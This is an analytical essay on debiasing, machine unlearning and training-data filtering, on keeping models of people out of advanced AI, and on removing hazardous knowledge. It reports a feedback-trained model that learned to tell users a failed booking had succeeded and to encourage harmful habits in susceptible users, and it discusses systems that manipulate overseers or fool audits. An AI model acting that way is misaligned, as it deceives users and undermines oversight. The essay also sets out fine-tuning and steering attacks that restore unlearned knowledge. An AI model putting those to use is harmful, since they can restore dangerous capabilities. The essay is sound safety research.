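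The decoder is one of the log-linear classifiers that debiasing researchers study. An unlearned model that has merely stopped giving an answer is therefore guarded against one such classifier, its own decoder. This is the best theoretical argument for treating debiasing and unlearning together.

Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to the forgotten class in the middle layers, and steered the model with those features while it ran. For most methods, steering restored the forgotten class at high rates, which suggests that unlearning had changed the final decision but left the features in place. Steering involves no further training, so it cannot have taught the class again, but the experimenter has to make sure that the added signal does not supply the answer by itself.

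A filtered model can also contain unwanted information, because the filter missed a document or the model inferred something from the remaining documents. But its training does not conceal that information. When talkie's filter let through text from after 1930, ordinary questions about the president in 1936 revealed it.

### Readers that recover it

A newly trained attacker is enough to recover information from debiased representations, so in this case the attacker in the third step does not have to be "stronger". Elazar and Goldberg's attacker outperformed their adversary with the same architecture and the same tweets. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result with an even simpler attacker. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, yet a logistic regression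 trained afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about them.

Nor does a later reader always succeed. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e to turn a representation X into a cleaned version Z = e(X), and a decoder d to rebuild X from Z and the attribute C. The training loss is

avg ‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, C)

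The decoder receives the attribute C separately, so Z does not need to carry it. The second term, the dependence statistic that PINT also uses, pushes Z and C towards independence. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is exactly independent of C, Z keeps H(X | C) of the information in X, the most any perfect eraser can keep.

On the biographies, new attackers identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, while occupation accuracy stayed at about 74%. With the same leakage, the previous best method kept occupation accuracy between 56% and 61%. The method did less well on representations from a LLaMA model, where attackers identified gender about 63% of the time. The proof also describes an ideal that finite training may not reach. It assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, which is not true of gender and occupation. Still, the results make it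 hard to argue that debiasing must always fail against nonlinear attackers.

Results for unlearning vary in a similar way. Retraining on related facts restored most of what the older methods had hidden, but it raised accuracy by less than six points after unlearning with the best combination Xiao and colleagues tested. The third step therefore applies to particular methods and attacks, not to either technique in general.

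The step mostly fails for filtering. Fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on Wikipedia text did not improve their performance on hazardous biology. Perturbing the models' activations raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were withheld. The other effective attacks supplied the missing text, either in the prompt or as training data.

### What a passed test is worth

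The fourth step overstates its conclusion, because a passed test is always some evidence of removal. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model that still had the information would pass. Suppose a model without the information always passes. If 95% of models that still have it also pass, because training pushed them to, a pass multiplies the odds of removal by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If only 10% of them pass, because nothing in their training targeted the test, a pass multiplies the odds by 10. These percentages are invented, but they show why a chance-level score is stronger evidence of removal for a filtered model than for an unlearned one.

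Research on both debiasing and unlearning warns against the same mistake, which is judging a method by the measure it was optimizing. For debiasing, Elazar and Goldberg concluded in 2018 that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that developers must check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. For unlearning, Deeb and Roger recommended in 2024 that anyone trying to remove knowledge from a model test the method against attacks that try to recover it. Ren and colleagues add that no theory currently guarantees that gradient-ascent methods remove the influence of the data, so developers using these methods can rely only on tests.

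### The three cases side by side

The table compares the main results. Its last column concerns a model that never had the unwanted information, attacked in the same way.

| Technique | Where the information survives | What the attacker needs | How much returns | Does a never-exposed model do as badly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Activations, computed afresh from each input | Many examples labelled with the attribute | 41% to 84% of the above-chance accuracy remains | No real equivalent exists |
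| LEACE, nonlinear attacker | Activations | Labelled examples and a network with a hidden layer | 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage among people with the same task label remains | No real equivalent exists |
| Older unlearning methods | Weights | A few hundred related facts, sometimes only text of similar form | At least 88% of the original accuracy, lucky guesses included | No: 31.2% on invented birthdays, where guessing gives 25% |
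| Filtering | Missed documents, clues in the remaining data, and the outside world | The missing text, in a prompt or as a large corpus | Nothing measurable from unrelated text, potentially everything from enough relevant text | Yes, since the filtered model is close to being one |

The LEACE figures come from He and colleagues' work with photographs. The same edit works almost perfectly against linear probes, so how much information can be recovered depends as much on the probe as on the technique.

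Debiasing has no equivalent of a model that was never exposed to the attribute, because every input carries it. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder without an adversary was trained without race labels, yet an attacker could identify race from its activations 64.5% of the time. Classifiers trained to predict race directly from the tweets reached 83.9%. An encoder would be unexposed only if the text itself contained no trace of race. Debiasing can therefore protect people only from someone who has the representation but not the original text.

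### The calculations

Raw accuracies hide most of the difference between the techniques, because they include correct guesses. The share of the signal that remains after correction is

(accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

These are the results for adversarial debiasing, with chance at 50%:

| Task and attribute | Points above chance, before and after | Share eliminated | Ratio of raw accuracies |
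|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5, 6.0 | 59% | 87% |
| Mention, race | 21.5, 13.1 | 39% | 88% |
| Mention, gender | 10.1, 8.5 | 16% | 97% |
| Mention, age | 9.4, 7.3 | 22% | 96% |

"Eliminated" here means this attacker could no longer read the information, which is weaker than removal. The small reductions are also uncertain. With 10,000 test tweets, chance alone can shift each accuracy by about one point, so the true figure for gender could be between roughly 2% and 30%.

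Recovery after unlearning requires the same correction. In the earlier example, where the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one 61.6%, the correction lowers the ratio from 88% to 81%. The unlearned model and the debiased sentiment encoder appear to retain about the same share of the signal before correction, at 88% and 87%, but the corrected figures are 81% and 41%.

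The correction matters more when scores are low. Xiao and colleagues' best method left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 31.6% after retraining, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The raw ratio is 55%, which would mean that over half of the knowledge came back, but the corrected ratio is only 20%. Sampling error also affects the result. Deeb and Roger estimate theirs at up to 5.5 points, which could move the corrected ratio anywhere between 69% and 94% in the example of 61.6% and 70%.

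### Why one ranking is impossible

Even corrected percentages are not comparable across the techniques, because the choice of measure can change the result within a single experiment. If the attacker on the sentiment encoder errs equally often for both groups, its guesses convey 0.062 bits about race per tweet before debiasing and 0.010 bits after. By that measure, adversarial training eliminated 83% of the leak instead of 59%. The percentage also depends on the starting point. A classifier can score 33.9 points above chance from the tweets themselves, and the 6.0 points left in the debiased representation are 18% of that.

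The attacks also differ in how much data they use. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker trained on 166,000 labelled tweets, while Deeb and Roger's used 628 questions. A filtered model has no single recovery percentage, because the share that "returns" rises with the amount of relevant text the attacker provides. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model caught up completely after 85 million tokens of biology text, but it would presumably have gained almost nothing after a few thousand.

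Some experiments have no baseline. Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences whose developers left viral genomes out of its training data. Fine-tuning it on such genomes improves some abilities that could be used for harm as well as good. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so nobody can calculate what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

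### Exchanging remedies

If the failures had a single cause, a remedy for one technique should work for the others. Reisizadeh and colleagues carried out something close to this test with PARS, a method that brings the adversary from debiasing into unlearning. The model trains to reduce

L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

where L_forget is the NPO objective and L_probe is the average loss of decoders that train to read the forgotten text from several hidden layers. The minus sign plays the same role as gradient reversal. Reisizadeh and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on a small part of the forget set.

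One test measured how closely the models could continue forgotten news articles word for word. The original model scored 56.3. NPO alone lowered the score to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning raised it to 41.5. With PARS, it rose from 0.9 to 26.8. On the questions about invented authors, PARS scored lower than NPO before the attack (13.0 against 18.6), but both models scored 20.4 after it. The remedy from debiasing thus helped against fine-tuning in one case and made no difference in the other. Training against an adversary that reads activations does not protect against every change an attacker can make to the weights.

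Filtering's counterpart in debiasing is the oldest remedy, leaving race and gender out of the inputs. It fails because the remaining inputs predict race and gender. Filtering a language model's training data could in principle fail the same way, since the remaining documents may imply what the filter deleted, but the two cases differ in degree. Word choice is a clue to race or age in a great deal of writing, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' small models seem to have learned almost nothing about hazardous biology from ordinary biology. A larger model that can reason at length might infer more from the same documents, and filtering would then fail for much the same reason as leaving out race.

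Researchers disagree about how closely erasing attributes or concepts is related to unlearning. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of image generators, calls them fundamentally different because concept erasure acts on meanings, while unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples, for instance to comply with privacy law. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction but notes that much unlearning research has moved from individual examples to concepts, since exact methods of deleting examples are little better than retraining the whole model.

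Some papers treat attribute removal as a kind of unlearning. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (2022) applies this idea to personal attributes in a model's representations, and *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) covers both features and individual data points in one mathematical framework. A shared framework shows that researchers can state the two goals in the same terms, but not that the methods fail for the same reason.

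Cooper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, between observed data and latent information. Removal methods target observed data, meaning the examples a model trained on, while suppression methods mostly target latent information, which the model can derive without having seen it stated. A writer's race is latent in the writing, so deleting training examples could not remove it. The founding year of the WHO is observed, and a developer could in principle remove it by retraining without the documents that state or imply it. Hazardous biology includes both kinds of information, which may be why both unlearning and filtering have been tried on it.

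### Recovery and acquisition

"Recovery" also means something different in each case. An attacker who reads race from a debiased representation infers something about a person who may not have been in the encoder's training data. An attacker who retrains an unlearned model gets back facts that the model learned earlier. If an attacker trains a filtered model on virology papers, the model gets its knowledge of virology from those papers.

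A never-exposed model makes it possible to separate recovery from teaching. Whatever it gains under an attack is acquisition, and any further success with the model under test is recovery:

recovery = (score of the tested model after the attack) − (score of a never-exposed model after the same attack)

Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays nearly provides both numbers. When the knowledge was confined to the first half of the layers, retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2%, so about 52 points were recovery. The control beat guessing by 6 points, which is the most that new learning could explain and may be due to chance.

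Many relearning experiments cannot make this subtraction because they lack a never-exposed model. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test on news articles, models unlearned with gradient difference scored 73.2 after the attack, and those unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 78.9. Both scores are well above the original model's 56.3, so the attack must have done more than restore what the models had learned before, but the experiment cannot show how much of the rest was recovery. Lee and colleagues did include a never-exposed model, and it relearned more slowly than a model trained to copy its outputs, which is good evidence of a trace in the copying model's weights.

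For a filtered model, recovery is close to zero by construction, apart from what the filter missed. It can also be negative. The models that Glarou and Jaggi trained with both filtering and gradient ascent were harder to teach medicine than models that had only been filtered. A negative value reflects an obstacle to learning, since knowledge of a subject cannot fall below zero.

An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge with a small amount of text that need not contain it, but acquiring knowledge the model lacks requires text that contains it, often a great deal. That requirement favours developers, who still have the documents they deleted. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. They infer that a developer could train the deleted material back into a copy of the model at reasonable cost, while an outsider would find this quite expensive.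 The outsider's cost depends partly on access to the material, and in medicine, their test case, much of it is free to download.

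## Whether models of people can be kept out of advanced AI

Nobody can write down everything people value, so most plans for safe advanced AI have the system learn it from what people do, say or approve of. Such a system needs a human model, which is an internal model of what people believe, want, approve of or will do. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that human models create their own dangers, and that more researchers should work on advanced AI that doesn't use them. Keeping human models out of an AI would be harder than removing race from a representation or virology from a language model, because almost everything people write contains evidence about people.

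### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first test it on invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. If the system knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it might produce a design that is convincing but not good, and such designs may be easier to find than good ones.

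Passing the inspection is weak evidence that a design is good if most bad designs would pass too. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit by reviewers whose judgment the system has not modelled. They compare a system that models people to a student who has studied only past exam papers, whose high score is weaker evidence of knowing the subject.

Leaving out human models would not make the audit fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design will change the system and try again, which favours versions that pass the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from a human model inside the system. A rough count supports them. Developers who only choose the best of 1,000 versions pass on at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of information about their judgment, while a million yes-or-no ratings can pass on up to a million bits.

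Human models could also make programming errors more harmful. If a bug makes a system pursue the wrong objective without limit, an objective about abstract puzzles seems less dangerous than one about human preferences with its sign reversed. Knowledge of psychology would help a faulty system manipulate its overseers, exploit their mistakes or hide its activities from them. Even if a system correctly cared about human values, someone could try to control it by threatening those values.

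Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think human models make the second risk only slightly more likely.

### What the proposal gives up

The difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant concede are serious. The main one is that tasks contain information about the people who set them. Transit networks serve human passengers, so a description of a transit planning task will include information about what passengers need. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. A system could therefore form an implicit human model even if nobody gave it data about people.

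It is also unclear how to make good use of a system that has no model of people. Skill at proving theorems or atomically precise manufacturing does not by itself produce a better future. Somebody has to turn human needs into formal tasks, and formal descriptions usually leave out things people care about. For some jobs, imitating human thought may work best.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took these objections further in a written reply and in a conversation with Garrabrant in 2021. On usefulness, he argued that an AI system could behave in a huge range of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves that range. The most useful systems are therefore those that acquire the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly, but a system that knows this much about what people want understands people very well.

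Avoiding human models also means giving up much of the human oversight of a system's reasoning. People can judge only the system's results, such as whether an answer in physics is correct, or they can also judge the reasoning behind them. Feedback on reasoning can stop a system from reaching good results in strange or dangerous ways, but it also gives the system far more information about people than checking its answers does, as Shah came to accept during the conversation. Without such feedback, the system would need a long search to discover how to reason, somewhat as evolution did, and perhaps nobody would understand the outcome.

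By then, Garrabrant's main reason for the proposal had changed. It may be feasible to inspect a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or people, but it is much harder to tell whether a system thinking about people intends to help or manipulate them. Developers could therefore forbid all thought about people and watch for violations. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought an AI system confined to science was likely to solve the whole safety problem. Garrabrant wanted to investigate the approach anyway because the alternatives also looked bad, whereas Shah considered using human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work.

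### What ordinary text reveals about its authors

Researchers can measure part of what language models have learned about people by having the models describe the author of a text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. They read the comments and labelled what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of. Because the labels were also inferences, this figure measures agreement with careful human readers rather than with verified facts.

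Deleting explicit statements gave limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, ages, dates, organizations and similar details, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the attributes that human readers had found easiest to spot, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% for those that had required some reasoning.

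Later systems combine weak clues across many posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) converts a user's posts into a network of linked facts and infers attributes from it, with success rates of 86.7% and 84.6% on two benchmarks. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and identifies individuals. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, had a language model summarize their posts, and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts are easier to find than people who hide their identity. The agent also found part of the information it needed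 on the web, so removing that information from its weights would not have stopped it.

Knowing who somebody is differs from knowing what they would believe or approve of, but these results show how little of the relevant knowledge looks like knowledge about people. In one example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. A filter for information about people would not target an article on Australian traffic rules.

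Training a language model to predict the next word also directly rewards it for learning about writers, because the next word depends on what the writer knows, believes and is trying to achieve. A better model of writers improves its predictions in almost every document.

### Applying the three techniques

Debiasing requires an attribute that can be labeled. Researchers can label race or gender, but no label covers everything a text implies about its author's mind. Even with such a label, perfect erasure would remove most of the information in an ordinary text, since little of it is independent of what the author knew, believed and wanted. A developer could erase something narrower, such as a reviewer's political views, but the system would still have the rest of its model of people.

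It is hard to choose a forget set for unlearning models of people. A physics textbook belongs in the retain set because of its physics, but it also belongs in the forget set because it shows what its author expected students to misunderstand and which explanations they would accept. The same is true of nearly all human writing. A developer could choose a narrower forget set, such as manuals on persuasion, but would struggle to verify the result, because Deeb and Roger's test works only for independent facts and an understanding of people is a broad skill.

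A model of people contains both precise facts and broad tendencies, and the difference matters for filtering. The precise facts include experimental findings on persuasion, the names and habits of the staff who review a system, and descriptions of a company's safety tests. These appear in a small share of documents, and a filter could plausibly catch most of them, as it did with virology.

The ability to predict what a person will say or accept is more like a tendency, because nearly all documents help teach it, rather than a particular set. Glarou and Jaggi could remove medicine by deleting a fifth of their data, but a developer would have to delete almost everything to remove the evidence about people. A model would also be more likely to infer missing knowledge about people than missing virology. The models in *Connecting the Dots* probably identified hidden cities because doing so improved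 thousands of predictions, and a model of people would improve far more of them.

### Approval as a teacher

Even a model that started with little knowledge of people could acquire it later. Developers usually train language models on human ratings after pretraining. Each rating contains information about what people like, and filtering the pretraining data does not remove that information.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training can teach. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion weights and had other language models play its users. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations with a thumbs-up and away from the others.

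In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the habits of users who would reward it for that.

When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to recognize them from their descriptions and treated everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. In that condition, the model did no worse on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily) than it had before training.

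Filtering the conversations used for training helped in some settings but backfired in others. Williams and colleagues used another language model to reject conversations with harmful replies. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about its success to avoid complaints. But training still rewarded it for avoiding complaints, and it began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

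These experiments do not show how much a model without any knowledge of people would learn from ratings, because Llama had already been trained on a lot of human text. Such a model would probably learn something, since the method only reinforces random variations in its replies that users like. But it would first have to find a successful trick by chance, which might take much longer. The simulated users also gave the kind of feedback that the researchers wanted to study.

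Real ratings reward agreement less strongly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between language models' answers, and used another model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the alternative did. The last column gives the difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is usually a fault.

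| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters preferred agreement only slightly overall, and often where the user was right. They favored agreement with invalid moral claims most in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. Raters slightly disfavored it in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. How much flattery a system learns therefore depends on who rates its answers and what they are asked to judge.

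Using an AI judge instead of people does not avoid the problem, because an AI judge that has learned from human text brings its own model of people into the training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasized selected values, such as supportiveness or empathy, than when the instructions played those values down.

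Evidence from actual use suggests that training a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up ratings can reward harmful behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement, and the most common subject was what a third person thought or felt. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The analysis measures potential harm more than actual harm.

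### Exploiting a habit or understanding a person

A system can learn to win approval without learning much psychology. It can learn that users complain less when it reports success, and exploit that pattern without learning why it holds. A general psychological model would also predict reactions to new situations, such as what the user will do on reaching the airport without a ticket. The model that targeted 2% of users had learned a more complicated pattern, but a link between certain descriptions and certain replies would be enough to explain its behaviour.

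This distinction matters because Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments depend on different kinds of human model. A single learned regularity can make an audit unreliable. If a system has learned that reviewers approve designs with detailed cost tables, the tables are no longer good evidence of a careful design. Deceiving alert overseers in an unfamiliar situation probably requires a more general model. If a developer removed general psychological knowledge but kept training on approval, large-scale manipulation might become less likely, but the audit would still not be independent.

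### What the theorems about world models prove

If every capable agent had to contain a model of its surroundings, a system that succeeds among people might need a general model of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Somebody who observes only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

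|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the observer offers the agent a series of bets. In each bet, the agent must perform the action many times, and its first move commits it to reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. The observer raises k until the agent switches options, and the switching point reveals P. If the agent performs the action 20 times and switches at around k = 7, P is about 0.35.

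The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.021, twice the probability itself, so a very competent agent can still contain almost no information about unusual reactions.

The theorem supports Shah's side of the argument for systems that deal with people. If an agent could reliably achieve long sequences of goals that depended on how people responded, its behaviour would have to encode the probabilities of those responses. The agent would therefore have some predictive model of people, whatever data it was trained on.

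The theorem doesn't show that a system trained for approval needs such a model. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. A chatbot trained to get a thumbs-up for its next reply is close to this case. Williams and colleagues likewise used conversations of only one or two turns, because training was unstable over longer ones.

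People's beliefs and feelings are also hidden, but the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in this version refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A system observes the rating a person gives but not the thoughts that led to it. So the theorems leave open whether a system could become very good at earning ratings without representing those thoughts.

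Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how an agent uses the model that its behaviour encodes. An agent might encode accurate probabilities of human responses and never use them to plan a deception.

### Training without human data

The strongest version of the proposal excludes all human text and human ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual environments that a program generates. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a similar idea, STEM AI, in which a system trains only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. The system's developers also inspect its internal workings to make sure that it isn't modeling anything else.

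No result on debiasing or unlearning bears directly on this version, because those techniques start with a network that already has the information, whereas a system trained only on generated problems would be more like an oracle model. The filtering experiments are therefore the closest evidence. They are mildly encouraging, since fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated text brought back nothing measurable. The world-model theorems are no obstacle either, because an agent has to encode only the environment in which it is competent, and this environment would contain no people.

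Some information about people would still get in. If developers pick the training problems by hand, their choices show what they find interesting or difficult, and each time they reject a version of the system, they reveal something about their standards. A system would probably learn little about how to deceive a particular engineer from a list of theorems, and it would learn less from problems generated at random. But no experiment has measured how much a highly capable system could infer from such traces.

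Capability is a bigger problem. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against themselves, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without a model of people, but these systems are narrow. The strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 learned from human text, and Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than to discover from scratch. Garrabrant thought researchers might fill some of this gap with theories of good decision-making, which describe ideal reasoning rather than human habits.

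A system trained without information about people can also acquire it during use, either from users' prompts or through a web search tool. Shah thought a science-only system would be safer if it were only somewhat more capable than people, but more dangerous if it were far more capable. If it had goals of its own and sought more resources, it would have a reason to study the people around it and might do so very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever and saw it as a temporary tool that could, for instance, invent technology that would make a safer approach possible.

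Garrabrant suspected that very powerful problem-solving may require reasoning about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. A system that could do this might work out how to influence whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant considered general reasoning about agents less frightening than a detailed model of humans, but was unsure whether developers could avoid it.

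### When a weaker human model would still help

Developers can make manipulation harder without removing every trace of people. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses as it can with a user whose messages it has read. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Withholding personal details from a model when it doesn't need them is easy and requires no unlearning.

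A company could also filter documents about its own reviewers and safety tests out of the training data. These documents contain specific facts that a model could not easily guess, so filtering should work better for them than for psychology in general. The company would have to keep the documents out of prompts and search results too. Unlearning the facts after training would be a worse choice, particularly if the company then trained the model on human ratings, because further training often restores suppressed knowledge. However, no experiment has tested whether training on human ratings restores suppressed knowledge of people.

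The choice of task can also reduce the need for a human model. Shah doubted the wider proposal but favoured steering AI development towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. In a system built for physics, any sign of reasoning about people would be a warning, so Garrabrant's kind of monitoring would be easier to apply. Finding no sign would be weaker evidence, because a probe can miss information that a network has stored in another form.

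A system that advises people could do harm with a weaker model of people. It might misread what a patient wants or fail to notice that a user is in distress, yet still model people well enough to flatter them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which at the start of a project. A chatbot or medical assistant can hardly work without modeling people.

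## Whether hazardous knowledge can be kept out of advanced AI

Hazardous technical knowledge is easier to delimit than knowledge of people. Much of it appears in a small share of documents, developers can write test questions about it, and a model can do most useful work without it. Whether a developer must remove this knowledge or can merely suppress it depends on what an attacker can do with the model. The answer differs for weights that anyone can download, a model available only through an interface, an agent that searches the web, and a system that does original research.

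### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it or alter its activations unmonitored, as often as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppressing hazardous knowledge in such a model is not enough, because a modest amount of further training undoes most unlearning methods. The model has to lack the knowledge altogether, and so far the most reliable way to achieve that is to keep the material out of its training data.

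An attacker can still teach the model the missing subject even after complete removal, so the protection depends on how expensive that is. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the need for computing power will not stop anyone. Their longest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for little extra money.

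O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the limiting factor for attackers. The attacks used scientific papers from WMDP, whose developers reported spending over $200,000 on the datasets and evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts. Dangerous material might be much harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a fairly harmless stand-in for it. But they caution that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the effect of fine-tuning on it.

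The $200,000 is a rough guide at best. It paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and for material on chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The data also has to be paid for only once, because whoever assembles it can pass it on.

The amount of text needed to relearn a filtered subject is just as uncertain. In the relearning experiments, one model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 100,000 tokens and another after 85 million. At roughly 8,000 tokens per research paper, that is about a dozen papers for the first model and more than 10,000 for the second. A dozen papers would not be an obstacle to anyone, so the argument that filtering makes dangerous knowledge hard to restore works only if dangerous subjects resemble the second case.

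Filtering also produces a collection of removed documents, which is exactly the text an attacker wants. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents. Any developer that filters its training data has to guard or destroy this collection.

Filtering one model's training data achieves little if attackers can download another model that contains the hazardous knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and the gap was narrower in its later tests. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps of 2026. If they do, filtering an open-weight model will protect the public only while every comparable open-weight model is also filtered, which no single developer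 can arrange.

### A model behind an interface

Suppression can be enough when a company keeps the weights and users can only send prompts. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen requests and answers. It acknowledges that these measures leave the stored knowledge unchanged and that a determined attacker may still get past them.

A persistent attacker needs only one success. If one attempt in 10,000 works and the attempts are independent, somebody who makes 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that hosts its own model can watch for repeated attempts, close the account and fix the weakness, so the attacker may never get that many attempts.

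Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, harmless-looking fine-tuning data may bring suppressed knowledge back. Filtering the original training data would limit the damage in both cases, because the thief or customer would have to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering a closed model's data is therefore more useful if the company doubts its own security or sells fine-tuning.

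### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind relies on safeguards that stop people from misusing the system. Another relies on the model's inability to help cause a particular harm. The developer identifies a capability the model would need in order to help, then shows that the model lacks it even when skilled people try to elicit it. If this argument succeeds, it holds even when users are malicious and the model's refusals fail.

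Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues have proposed tampering with a model to test whether it lacks a capability. If many different attacks on the weights and activations fail to produce the capability, the model probably lacks it. The weakness of this test, as of Deeb and Roger's, is that experiments measure only the attacks somebody tried, while the developer needs to know what the best possible attack would achieve. Failed attacks therefore give a lower bound on what somebody could recover, but no upper bound. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own work and think other attacks would probably extract more from their filtered models.

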